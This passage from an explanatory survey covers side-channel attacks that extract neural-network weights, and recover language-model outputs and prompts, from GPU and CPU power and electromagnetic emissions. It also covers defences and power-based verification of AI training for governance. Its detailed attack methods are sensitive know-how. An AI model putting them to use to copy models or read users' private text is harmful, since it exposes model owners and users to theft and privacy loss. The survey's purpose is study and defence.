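Rounding causes much of the difficulty. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8, adding a product of either 0.002 or 0.003 gives 8 after rounding, so two candidate weights that predict these products look identical in that trace. The total tends to grow as the GPU adds more products, so weights late in a filter are the hardest to tell apart from candidates with similar values.

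Rounding also reduces the effect of errors in the recovered weights. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 percent of the running totals matched the originals again within a few additions. ReLU removes further errors by turning all negative numbers, correct or not, into zero. As a result, a copy of the small classifier made from 5,000 perfect traces was about as accurate as the original, which scored 84.45 percent, even though many of the copied weights were inexact.

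### Why deeper layers are harder

In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, attacking more layers required more traces, contrary to what Horvath and colleagues expected. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, 500 perfect traces were enough to approximate the second layer, but the third took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The whole network took 20,000. ResNet-18, in which they counted 21 layers, has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but they did not recover it with 200,000 traces and about 2,400 hours of GPU time.

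Correlation analysis needs inputs that vary, but a classifier gradually discards the details that distinguish images of the same class. The values in its later layers therefore vary less from image to image, and many are always zero. Qaiss and colleagues partly solved this problem by choosing, for each weight, the position in the image where its input took the most distinct values. Without this change, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

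The random weights in BarraCUDA's target also represent trained weights poorly. When Qaiss and colleagues filled their small classifier with random weights between −5 and 5, the computed values grew too large for 16 bits from the fourth layer onwards. The attack then got every weight in the later layers wrong, whereas it got much further with trained weights.

Realistic noise reverses that advantage. The team repeated the simulated BarraCUDA attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 with real images, this time requiring the attacker to use recovered values instead of the true ones. The table compares the two simulations, which had the same noise and 12.24 million traces each.

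| Simulated attack | First layer exactly right | Second layer exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, true earlier values supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights, attacker's own earlier values | 33.9% | 1.74% |

Several things changed at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from spreading errors. The first layer has no layer before it, so its lower score must come from the trained weights, the real images or mistakes earlier in the same filter. The collapse in the second layer is probably due much more to errors from the first. The attacks on real GPUs avoided this problem by stopping after one or two layers. According to Qaiss and colleagues, nobody has yet recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device such as a Jetson.

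A partial copy can still be useful. The attacker can tell roughly where the extraction starts to fail, because the best candidate no longer stands out clearly from the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and train the rest. In the simulations, this reduced the training data needed, and adversarial images made on such copies fooled the original network more often than images made on a copy trained from scratch.

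Networks that use 8-bit integers, like the one in Kraken, may be easier to copy because their running totals are 32-bit integers, which don't round when the GPU adds a small product. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer networks may be more vulnerable but did not test this. The loss of variety in deeper layers would presumably affect these networks too.

### From a Jetson to a data centre

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker could extend the method to desktop and data-centre GPUs by finding every SM on the chip and placing a probe over each one in use, but they didn't try it. An H100 has up to 132 SMs, compared with eight on the Orin Nano, and a large network spreads its weights across them. An attacker with one probe would have to move it many times and record a new set of traces at each position.

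The extra SMs wouldn't necessarily drown out the signal, since a near-field probe mostly picks up the circuits directly beneath it. The sampling rate isn't a serious barrier either. The attack on the Jetson Nano needed at least 5 billion readings per second at 920 megahertz, or about 5.4 per clock cycle. The same ratio on an RTX 4090 running at 2,565 megahertz would require about 14 billion readings per second, which the oscilloscope used in Kraken can already deliver.

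Cooling is a bigger problem. An Orin Nano uses roughly 7 to 15 watts and can run without its heatsink if a small fan cools it, but an H100 can draw 700 watts. Horvath and colleagues warn that even a consumer card such as the RTX 4090 could easily be damaged if its heatsink is removed without suitable cooling equipment, and that it may overheat and shut down during the attack. BarraCUDA's recordings took between one and ten days, which is a long time to keep a data-centre server open with a probe on its chip.

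A shared server would also weaken the warp-level model, which requires the attacker to know all the inputs that a warp processes together. If the server batches requests from many users, the attacker won't know some of those inputs. They could predict only the running totals that depend on their own inputs, and the rest would again be noise. This problem doesn't arise on a camera or robot that the attacker owns, because all the inputs are the attacker's own.

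## Attacks on language models, 2025 to 2026

The attacks described so far mostly targeted image classifiers, which produce an answer in a single pass. A language model runs many times to write one answer, and an attacker may want the text as well as the network. Researchers have recovered words from the processor of a small computer, but physical measurements of GPUs have revealed much less, such as a model's approximate size or the length of its answer.

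### One pass for the prompt, then one per token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first pass, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of its answer. In each later pass, called a decode pass, it adds the previous token to the text and produces the next one. The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each decode pass processes only one new token.

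Prefill reads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so arithmetic limits its speed. Each decode pass reads the weights again for a single token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Prefill therefore runs as a few long GPU kernels and decoding as many short ones, according to *PAGE404* (2026), a study of attacks on shared GPUs. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.2 billion weights, which take up 2.5 billion bytes at 16 bits each. An RTX 4090 reads about a trillion bytes per second, so each decode pass takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, which is long enough for many sensors to detect.

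Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded the same model on a Raspberry Pi 5. Their trace of a five-token answer shows one large segment for prefill and four smaller ones for decoding. Within a single pass, they could distinguish the model's 16 transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most of the network. An attacker could therefore count tokens and layers without a classifier.

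The table compares their set-up with the far-field experiments in *Kraken* and with the *Energon* attack (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which uses the GPU's own telemetry.

| | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues, far field | Alhalawani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | GTX 1660 Ti (laptop) and A40 GPUs | RTX 4090 GPU | Raspberry Pi 5 processor |
| Sensor | The GPU's power and temperature readings | Antenna and software radio | Near-field magnetic probe and oscilloscope |
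| Readings per second | 7 | 4 million | 500 million (calculated from trace length) |
| Distance | None, because the attack uses software | 25 and 100 centimetres | On the underside of the circuit board |
| Attacker needs | An account on the same GPU, profiling traces of candidate models | Architecture and inputs, plus seven neighbouring weights to find an eighth | A similar device for profiling, the model's public weights |
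| Recovered | Model family and size, from a list | Number of tokens, likely values of single weights | Generated words, and prompts with a fixed wording |

### Model size from power and temperature

Chaudhuri and colleagues first ran a small translation model on the laptop GPU. The model's encoder reads the whole input in one pass, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. Power rose in steps, to about 6 watts during encoding and 20 watts during decoding. A small image network stayed at about 27.5 watts.

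The researchers attribute the steps to the decoder's growing input, because each new word depends on all the earlier ones. They also report that models with more layers produced more steps, which this explanation doesn't predict. The larger models may have run for longer, so the meter took more readings while the power climbed. The meter took only seven readings per second, which is too slow for the steps to correspond to individual layers.

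The main experiments used the A40, a data-centre card. The team ran each model repeatedly for 120 seconds, which gave about 840 readings each of power and temperature. They recorded 100 such traces per model and trained classifiers on 80 percent of them.

| Models | What the classifier identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine transformers built by the team | Number of attention heads: 8, 12, 16 or 32 | 100% |
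| The same nine | Number of layers, once the heads were known | 96.25–100% |
| Eight public language models | Family, out of four | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Eight public image transformers | Family, out of four | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |

Attention heads are parallel parts of the calculation that relates tokens to one another. Within a family, the classifiers always identified the right version of the model.

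These results show that an attacker can pick a model from a short list, but they don't show that power readings reveal the number of attention heads. The four versions of T5, one of the language families, differ greatly in size as well as in their number of heads (8, 12, 16 and 32). A classifier that outputs "32 heads" may only be detecting that the largest model uses the most power. In a standard design, the number of heads itself barely affects the amount of arithmetic, because the heads divide the same calculation among them.

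The researchers also let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, whereas a busy server's GPU would already be warm. With another program running on the GPU, they still identified the language family 89.25 percent of the time on average.

Chaudhuri and colleagues imagine an attacker who rents one partition of a GPU while the victim uses another. NVIDIA's partitioning system, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each customer separate memory and processing units, but all partitions share one power meter. The A40 doesn't support MIG, so the team's experiments couldn't test that exact situation. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, later confirmed on an A100 that a program confined to one partition could read the whole card's power without administrator rights. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri's team that operators should turn telemetry off when they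 use MIG for sensitive work.

### An RTX 4090 from a metre away

In the far-field half of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues pointed an antenna at an intact graphics card while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded from 25 centimetres with the computer's glass panel removed, and from 100 centimetres through glass.

The researchers tuned the receiver to 2,565 megahertz, the card's core clock frequency, although the memory gave off a much stronger signal. They expected the core clock's signal to reveal more about individual weights because the clock is closer to the circuits that process them.

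In answers of one to five tokens, each token produced a clearly visible block in the trace. The first block was always the longest, which prefill would explain. Larger batches made the blocks longer, but not in proportion to the batch size, so an attacker would need recordings of the same model on a similar card to estimate the batch size from their duration. The researchers show example traces for both effects but don't report how accurately an attacker could measure the token count or batch size.

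A test for signs of the weights, like the one in *BarraCUDA*, compared traces recorded with a fixed weight to traces recorded with a randomly changing one. With 300,000 traces, the difference was clear. Each batch contained the same input 32 or 128 times, which should strengthen the signal, but a public service would normally batch different inputs together.

Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer. The GPU adds eight products before storing the result, so the stored number depends on eight weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs from 100 centimetres away, or 2 million traces in total. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

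An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights would also have to guess their combined contribution, a 32-bit number, which could multiply the number of candidates by about 4.3 billion. The attacker would also have to keep that contribution constant while changing the input to the eighth weight. Ordinary text doesn't allow this, for the same reason that the near-field attack's chosen inputs don't work on language models. Horvath and colleagues suggest that forcing these values might take something like a laser fault attack, which disturbs the chip with light and requires close access.

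The source of the signal is also uncertain. With batches of 128, monitoring software reported a clock of 2,865 megahertz, but the signal at that frequency was negligible and the useful signal stayed at 2,565 megahertz. The researchers suspect that the clock was switching between the two frequencies. They call the far-field study exploratory and say that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

### Recovering words from a Raspberry Pi

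Alhalawani and colleagues got much closer to reading a model's output, but on a CPU instead of a GPU. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models locally.

After the last transformer block, the model holds a list of 2,048 numbers called the last hidden state. It turns this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens, and z contains the tokens' scores, which the model uses to choose the next token. The Raspberry Pi takes 22.5 milliseconds to multiply every row of W by the same h. The processor's emissions during this time therefore depend heavily on h, which largely determines the next token.

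The first attack aimed to identify which of 50 health- and privacy-related words, such as "cancer" and "depression", a model had generated. The researchers asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of the words, so the secret word was always the second token. They recorded 120,750 traces, or 2,415 per word, and turned each into a spectrogram, an image of the strength of each frequency over time. An image classifier trained on 70 percent of the spectrograms identified the word in 97.2 percent of the test traces. Classifiers that used the raw traces were right at most 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, the spectrogram method was right 89 percent of the time.

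This classifier can identify only the 50 words on its list. When the researchers gave it medical words outside the list, it often chose a listed word with high confidence. An attacker might still conclude that the user was discussing their health.

The second attack estimates the hidden state from the trace, then multiplies the estimate by W, which is public, to score the whole vocabulary. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the true one was (3, 1). If the rows of W were (2, 1) for "flu", (2, 0) for "cold" and (−1, 2) for "car", the scores would be 7, 6 and −1, so "flu" would score highest. If the attacker estimated the hidden state as (3, −1), the scores would be 5, 6 and −5. The attacker would wrongly choose "cold", but "flu" would still be second. An inexact estimate can therefore still give related words high scores.

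For the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first among all 128,256 tokens in 94.3 percent of traces. This test was not very different from choosing from a list, because every trace came from the same sentence pattern and each word therefore always produced the same hidden state. The training data contained only 50 different hidden states, so the estimator could do well by matching each trace to one of them.

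The results for 25 words left out of training are more informative. At first, the correct token was among the top 100 for only 11.8 percent of traces. The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state, so that the estimator could learn the differences between words, and trained it to rank the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary. These changes raised the figure to 67 percent, with a median rank of 54, but the correct token was in the top five for 0.0 percent of traces.

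Narrowing 128,256 tokens to 100 removes about 10 of the 17 bits needed to identify one. An attacker might use the surrounding words to narrow the choice further. But some of the unseen words were medical, like the training words, so a fixed list of 100 common medical words might also have contained some of them. A comparison with such a list would show how much of the result came from the trace.

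The hidden state also contains information about the prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues trained another model on about 2.6 million software-generated examples to reconstruct prompts from hidden states. When the hidden states were estimated from 1,024 traces, the reconstructed prompt contained the exact secret word 88.7 percent of the time. One typical result was "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words", which has the same meaning as the original. In another, "sadness" became "sleep". The test prompts differed only in the secret word, so the attack hasn't yet recovered varied, real questions.

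The set-up also made the attack easier. The researchers fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 megahertz to keep the timing stable. They also modified the program to send a signal through one of the board's pins, and used that signal to find the final multiplication in the test traces as well as the training traces. They expect an attacker could find the multiplication without the signal by matching patterns in the trace, but they didn't test this. They left GPUs, which have faster clocks and parallel arithmetic, to future work.

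### Private facts in a model's memory

Some newer language models keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation, called a recurrent state, and update it with every token. Fu and colleagues tested whether reading this summary reveals what the user said earlier. They built a small part of the calculation on an FPGA with a 10-megahertz clock and sampled the board's power 40 million times per second. They assume an attacker who has physical access to the board, knows the model and has profiled other people's conversations.

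In one experiment with 64 fictional people, the attack identified a private fact about 49 of them and a secret word for 42. There were four options for each, so guessing would get about 16 right. The test took about 6,400 recordings per person, including control runs. The circuit was much slower and simpler than a GPU. Every run followed the same schedule, so the leak came from the numbers it processed, not from differences in timing.

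### Text revealed by the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few to run for each token based on the token and its context. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, uses four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. Someone who knows which experts ran can infer the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much text can be recovered from a model's expert choices. The model picks four of 32 experts in each layer. The 35,960 possible combinations give at most 15.1 bits of information per layer, or about 363 bits across all 24 layers. Because the router uses some combinations more than others and the information from different layers overlaps, the researchers put the true amount at no more than about 206 bits. Identifying one token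 in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits. They trained a network on the expert choices for 100 million tokens, and it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in new 32-token passages, compared with 63.1 percent for a simpler network that looked at each token separately.

Nuriyev and Kulp took the expert choices directly from the model. They consider it plausible that power draw or electromagnetic emissions could reveal the choices, but they didn't measure either.

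*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did obtain the choices, but through software side channels rather than physical ones. The attacker runs a program on the victim's machine that monitors shared caches, memory pages or the GPU's performance counters. The attack recovered 92.8 percent of response tokens from a model on a CPU and 82.5 percent from one on an RTX A6000 GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp cite both papers as examples of physical side channels, although neither measured power or a magnetic field. *SparLeak* (2026), which doesn't use power either, reports 87.3 percent success in recovering tokens on shared GPUs from which parts of the stored context a model reads for each token.

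The prompt is harder to recover than the answer. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so Ding and colleagues could see only how many tokens each expert processed. When prompts followed a known template, these totals identified which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned with 99.8 percent accuracy. For freely worded prompts to the same model, accuracy was 56.5 to 68.8 percent, even with exact totals taken from the model. During decoding, each pass shows the experts for one token. A physical attack that could identify experts would likewise get only totals for the prompt, but each token's experts for the answer.

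Fu and colleagues measured an effect of expert choice on a GPU's power use. They read the total power of an A100 50 times per second from an ordinary account while Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a small mixture-of-experts model, ran in one partition. The model held a summary of a fictional author's comments, and the attacker tried to estimate the author's age. Each batch combined the author's session with 15 identical copies of a public session, and all 16 continued with the same public text. If the author's session needed experts that the copies didn't, the GPU had more work and the batch took longer. The attacker could tell when the batch finished because the power dropped.

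The attacker repeated this with four different public sessions, which took 320 seconds per author, and compared the timings with profiles of other authors. Across 60 authors, the estimated age was wrong by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age from the training data. In a more realistic version, one user both sent the requests and read the power, with an average error of 9.6 years. This attacker needed to continue another user's session and combine it with sessions the attacker chose, which the operator of an ordinary service has little reason to allow.

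This attack measures roughly how many extra experts ran, but recovering text, as Nuriyev and Kulp did, requires knowing which ones ran. The experts in a layer are usually the same size and do the same calculation with different weights, so their power traces should look very similar. Large services often spread experts across several GPUs, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest an attacker could watch which GPU becomes active. Nobody has yet shown that this works with a physical sensor.

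## Countermeasures and how well they have been tested

Researchers have proposed many defences against these attacks but have tested few of them on a GPU. Some weaken the signal, and others add noise to it. Masking and shuffling make it harder to link power use to the secret values, and access controls limit who can read the chip's own power meters.

### Weakening the signal

The simplest defence is to keep attackers away from the hardware. When Horvath and colleagues reported BarraCUDA to NVIDIA, the company acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. Data centres already control who enters, so they can follow this advice with little extra effort, and it would stop both cable sensors and near-field probes. It doesn't help makers of cameras or drones, whose customers own the devices.

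Far-field attacks use antennas that work from a distance, so locking the room may not be enough. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues argue that metal shielding alone would stop these attacks, but they didn't test it. They concede that shielding is less useful against near-field attacks, because someone with full access to the device can remove it.

The thickness of metal needed for a shield depends on the frequency of the field. An alternating field falls to about 37 percent of its strength over one skin depth, δ = √(2ρ/(ωμ)), where ρ is the metal's resistivity, ω is 2π times the frequency and μ is its magnetic permeability. For copper, δ is about 0.9 micrometres at 5 gigahertz, 0.46 millimetres at 20 kilohertz and 2 millimetres at 1 kilohertz. A thin copper sheet can therefore block radio emissions but lets through much of the low-frequency field around a power cable. A 5-gigahertz wave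 has a wavelength of 6 centimetres, so it can still escape through ventilation openings of a similar size.

Mohammadi and colleagues also list filters that smooth the supply current. They say shielding and filtering are expensive but barely slow the chip. A filter would need to be large to hide a network's steps. If a convolution draws an extra 100 watts for 5.2 milliseconds, or 0.52 joules, and the 12-volt supply may sag by 5 percent, the capacitor must satisfy ½C(12² − 11.4²) = 0.52. C is then about 0.074 farads, more than a hundred times the capacitance of a typical capacitor on a graphics card. A smaller filter would remove fast changes, but attackers who target weights measure those changes at the chip itself, where a filter on the supply cable has little effect.

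Maia and colleagues suggest processing very small batches, such as one image at a time, so that the signal at the cable never becomes strong and steady. This wastes much of the GPU's capacity. They acknowledge that a better sensor would work with smaller batches. The CLAIRVOYANCE team had already recorded usable radio signals from single images.

### Adding noise and decoy work

Maia and colleagues measured the effect of background work. They first ran a stress test, which keeps the GPU constantly busy, alongside the victim network and found that it completely distorted the signal. They then increased the background load on a GTX 1080 in stages. Light loads had little effect, but the classifier's accuracy fell below 50 percent when the extra work took up about 45 to 50 percent of the GPU's capacity.

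The defender therefore gives up roughly half the GPU and pays for the extra power. The victim network in this test used only 10 to 45 percent of the GPU alone, which left room for the extra work, but a busier network would have to slow down. Another customer's work could provide the noise without wasting energy, but sharing the GPU would expose the network to software attacks.

The test also favoured the defender, because the classifier had trained only on clean traces. An attacker who knew about the background program could record training traces with it running. Maia and colleagues state that their attacker does not try to get around countermeasures. Background work did little to stop the Energon attack, which only had to pick a model's family from a short list.

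Random noise can also help protect weights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a design that adds noise with ring oscillators, small circuits that switch on and off continuously. Doubling the noise strength means an attacker needs about four times as many traces. This delays an attacker who owns the device and could defeat one who can record only a single run.

Jamming could work against antennas, since a busy WiFi router interfered with them to some extent at close range. But a jammer would have to cover the whole band from 5 to 6 gigahertz and would disrupt WiFi.

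Maia and colleagues also tried decoy steps. They ran an extra convolution, normalization or pooling step on a copy of the data at various points in a network and discarded the result. The classifier still labelled every step correctly, but the attacker couldn't tell which ones mattered and reconstructed the wrong network. The decoys add a delay proportional to their number and size. The researchers don't say how many decoys they needed or how much the reconstructed network differed from the original.

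They also suggest running the network on unusual software, for which the attacker has no training traces. This protects the network only until the attacker gets hold of the software.

### Masking the values

Correlation analysis works because the attacker can predict the numbers that the chip handles. Masking makes those numbers unpredictable. For each run, the chip picks a random number r, splits the input x into two shares, r and x − r, and multiplies each by the weight w:

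wx = wr + w(x − r)

For example, a chip might multiply an input of 11 by a weight of 5 using 8-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 255. If one share of the input, r, is 200, the other is 11 − 200 = −189, which becomes 67 after adding 256. Multiplying each share by 5 gives 1,000 and 335, which become 232 and 79. Their sum is 311, which becomes 55, the correct answer. Because r changes with every run, neither product on its own matches the attacker's prediction. A fully masked network also keeps the shares separate between layers, so the chip never stores the 55.

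Steps such as ReLU are harder to mask because they depend on whether x is negative, which neither share reveals, so designers have to build special circuits for them. In *MaskedNet* (2019), Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu masked most of a small two-valued network but protected the sign bit only by hiding, which makes the power depend less on the data. About 40,000 traces were enough to detect the sign bit with 99.99 percent confidence. A second-order attack, which combines readings from both shares, needed considerably fewer. Their later design, *BoMaNet* (2020), was the first neural network accelerator to mask every operation.

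According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), a more recent masked FPGA design passed a first-order test with up to one million traces. The test checks one moment at a time, so it doesn't rule out second-order attacks. Attackers can defeat masking with higher-order attacks like the one Horvath and colleagues used in *Kraken*. But a second-order attack combines measurements from two moments, along with their noise, so masking should work better on a noisy GPU than on a quiet FPGA.

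### Shuffling and other changes to the arithmetic

Both BarraCUDA and Kraken recommend shuffling as well as masking. If the chip carries out n multiplications in random order, each one happens at a given moment in only 1/n of the runs. The correlation at that moment falls to 1/n of what it was, so the attacker needs n² times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the readings from all n moments, the increase is only about n times.

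With shuffling, BarraCUDA's attack on a filter with 27 weights would need 540 million traces and about nine months of recording, up from 20 million traces and ten days. The increase should be even larger, because the attack predicts a running total that depends on the order of the products. The researchers didn't test shuffling. They warn that masking would slow the network down, perhaps too much for real-time systems.

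Horvath and colleagues also propose a lower-overhead change for networks with 16-bit weights. Normally the GPU starts each running total at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. Each has 35,330 candidates, so there would be about 1.25 billion pairs. If analysis time grew in proportion, it would rise from six minutes to about 147 days.

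That obstacle applies only to the first weight of each filter, since an attacker who recovers it can recover the rest one at a time. It also requires a bias, which EfficientNet's convolutional layers lack, so the researchers added biases to the first layer for their experiment. It can't be used in networks with 8-bit weights because their biases are stored in a different number format from the running totals.

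*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that shuffling doesn't stop an attacker from identifying an activation function by its running time. The paper's method makes that timing harder to analyse, and tests on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller showed much less leakage. The table lists the overheads reported in that paper, *MaskedNet*, and *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*.

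| Defence | Cost compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Partial masking (*MaskedNet*) | 7,248 clock cycles per run instead of 3,192 |
| Full masking | 3.5 percent more time, 5.9 times the circuit area |
| Threshold implementation, a related form of masking | 64 percent more area, 5.5 times the energy |
| Desynchronized activations | 2.8 to 11 percent more time for a layer of 4,096 neurons |

None of these figures comes from a GPU. A chip designer can accept a larger circuit to save time, but the owner of a GPU can't change its circuits and would have to mask in software, which would at least double the number of multiplications. Masking also suits whole numbers better than the floating-point numbers that many GPU networks use. Floating-point numbers don't wrap around, and a small value loses digits when the chip adds a large random number to it. Horvath and colleagues conclude in *BarraCUDA*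 that protecting NVIDIA's implementations remains an open problem.

### Why masking leaves the architecture visible

Masking changes the values the chip processes, but not the order of the steps or their relative lengths. Using two shares doubles the multiplications for every filter, so a 5×5 filter still needs nearly three times as many as a 3×3 one. Pooling still starts only after the convolution finishes.

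Masking randomizes only the values in the computation, which the power-cable attack by Maia and colleagues does not use. The attacker would need new training traces from a masked network, but could still record them using random weights. Mohammadi and colleagues are therefore too broad in listing masking as a defence against power and electromagnetic attacks in general.

Shuffling within a layer has the same limitation, and so does balanced logic, which switches the same number of bits whatever the data. To hide the architecture, a defender has to disguise the steps themselves, for example by making them all last equally long. In the Titan V test set, convolutions and similar steps averaged 5.2 milliseconds and made up about a third of all steps, while the others averaged about 0.6 milliseconds. Stretching every step to at least 5.2 milliseconds would make the networks take at least 2.4 times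 as long, and the steps would still draw different amounts of power.

### Restricting software readings

Developers have widely deployed a fix only for energy counters. Linux now restricts access to Intel's RAPL counter. The restriction doesn't slow the processor, but monitoring programs now need administrator rights.

DeepTheft bypassed the restriction through Docker containers and, in another experiment, by reading the processor's clock frequency instead. Restricting access to one reading is therefore not enough if software can still access another that closely follows power consumption. Software restrictions do not affect sensors outside the chip.

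In its reply to the Energon researchers, NVIDIA left the equivalent decision for GPUs to operators, who can turn telemetry off. Providing fewer power readings per second instead would not be enough, since Energon worked with only seven.

### What NVIDIA's confidential computing covers

NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to keep a customer's data and code secret even from the company that runs the server. The GPU encrypts its traffic with the main processor, and processor features isolate the customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown when running the language model Qwen 3.5 on its Blackwell GPUs.

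Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that NVIDIA puts "Advanced physical and side-channel attacks" out of scope. NVIDIA's own white papers use narrower wording. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list the same two exclusions in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

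Both white papers cover some side channels. Confidential mode stops the server's management controller from reaching customer data and disables a common debugging connection. It also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which would block attacks that rely on them. But the sections on side channels don't mention measuring power or magnetic fields.

NVIDIA promises protection against "basic physical attacks" and gives the example of an interposer, a device that records traffic on the connections between chips. A near-field probe over an exposed chip is presumably too sophisticated to count as basic. A $3 sensor beside a cable is simpler to use than an interposer, but encryption doesn't protect against it either. The GPU has to decrypt the data before calculating with it, so each step should still draw about as much power as it would without encryption.

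Confidential computing may help prevent attacks by other customers on the same machine. The modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so no other customer can read the power meter from a neighbouring partition. The management controller can still read basic information about the card's health, but their white paper doesn't specify whether that includes power draw.

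Maia and colleagues also told vendors about the power-cable attack but report no response. They note that nobody can tell from application logs whether attackers have already used the method, because the sensor is passive.

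## Using the same signal to check what a GPU is doing, 2026

The power signal that helps an attacker copy a network could also help an inspector check how a company or country uses its GPUs. In 2026, researchers tested whether they could tell from such measurements if a GPU was training a network, running a trained one (inference) or doing unrelated work.

### Why an inspector would measure from outside

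Some proposals for regulating AI set limits on the computation in a training run. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, for example, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. To enforce such a limit, an inspector has to know what the chips are doing.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes finding all the chips from checking that the declared ones do what their owner says. Electricity records can help with the first task but are much less useful for the second. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, but its power use, measured from outside, does not identify it as an AI site. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also treats readings taken at a data centre's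 perimeter as clues that need to be backed by other evidence.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a government might guard its AI code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons, which would prevent inspectors from reading the code that the chips run. They therefore look for ways to recognise training from high-level measurements such as power draw.

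The chips could also monitor themselves, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same chip would then both do the work and check it. The chip's supplier may be in a country the inspector doesn't trust, and fixing a security flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Inspectors can instead add a separate sensor to existing chips and control its design themselves.

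An inspector who wants to know whether a GPU is doing training, inference or other work needs much less detail than Maia and colleagues, who tried to identify each step of a network. Choosing among these three options takes at most 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3), compared with about 232 bits to identify a sequence of 100 layers, each of one of five types. The inspector can use several seconds of the trace for a single answer and doesn't need to find where each step begins. Missing an activation would spoil a reconstruction of the network, but it doesn't affect the inspector's answer.

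### Training, inference or something else

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces with their current probe on the supply wires of one H200 NVL. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

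They summarised each trace in 30 numbers, mostly the share of the signal's power in different frequency bands. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, in two stages. The first stage classifies the work as AI or not, and the second classifies AI work as training or inference.

The classifier was right for 97 percent of traces, whereas always answering "training" would have been right for 55 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it only on models that were not in its training data, so it must have learned something that different language models have in common. None of the 30 numbers depends on the signal's overall strength, which should help the method work on other GPUs, but they tested only one.

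The inference recordings contain passes similar to prefill but no decoding, although a chatbot can spend much of its time decoding. The researchers also chose their settings so that every training trace contained at least one complete weight update. The 97 percent figure therefore does not cover recordings too short to include an update.

### Why the weight update gives training away

Each training iteration has three phases. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples. The backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer update changes the weights to reduce it. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update distinguished training most clearly.

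The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. The update does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. Adam, a common optimizer, reads four numbers for each weight: the weight, its gradient (the result of the backward pass) and two running averages. It then writes back the new weight and both averages. If each number takes two bytes, that is 14 bytes for roughly a dozen calculations, or about one calculation per byte. The update is therefore limited by memory speed, like the pooling and activation steps that were hard for Maia and colleagues' classifier to tell apart.

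The GPU draws less power while its arithmetic units wait for data. For a model with eight billion weights, the update moves 112 billion bytes, which takes at least 23 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed of about 4.8 trillion bytes per second. The trace should therefore contain a dip of roughly that length in every iteration. Gargiulo and Kulp did observe a quieter period during the update, with more of its signal at low frequencies than in the other phases. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

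### Would a cheap sensor be enough?

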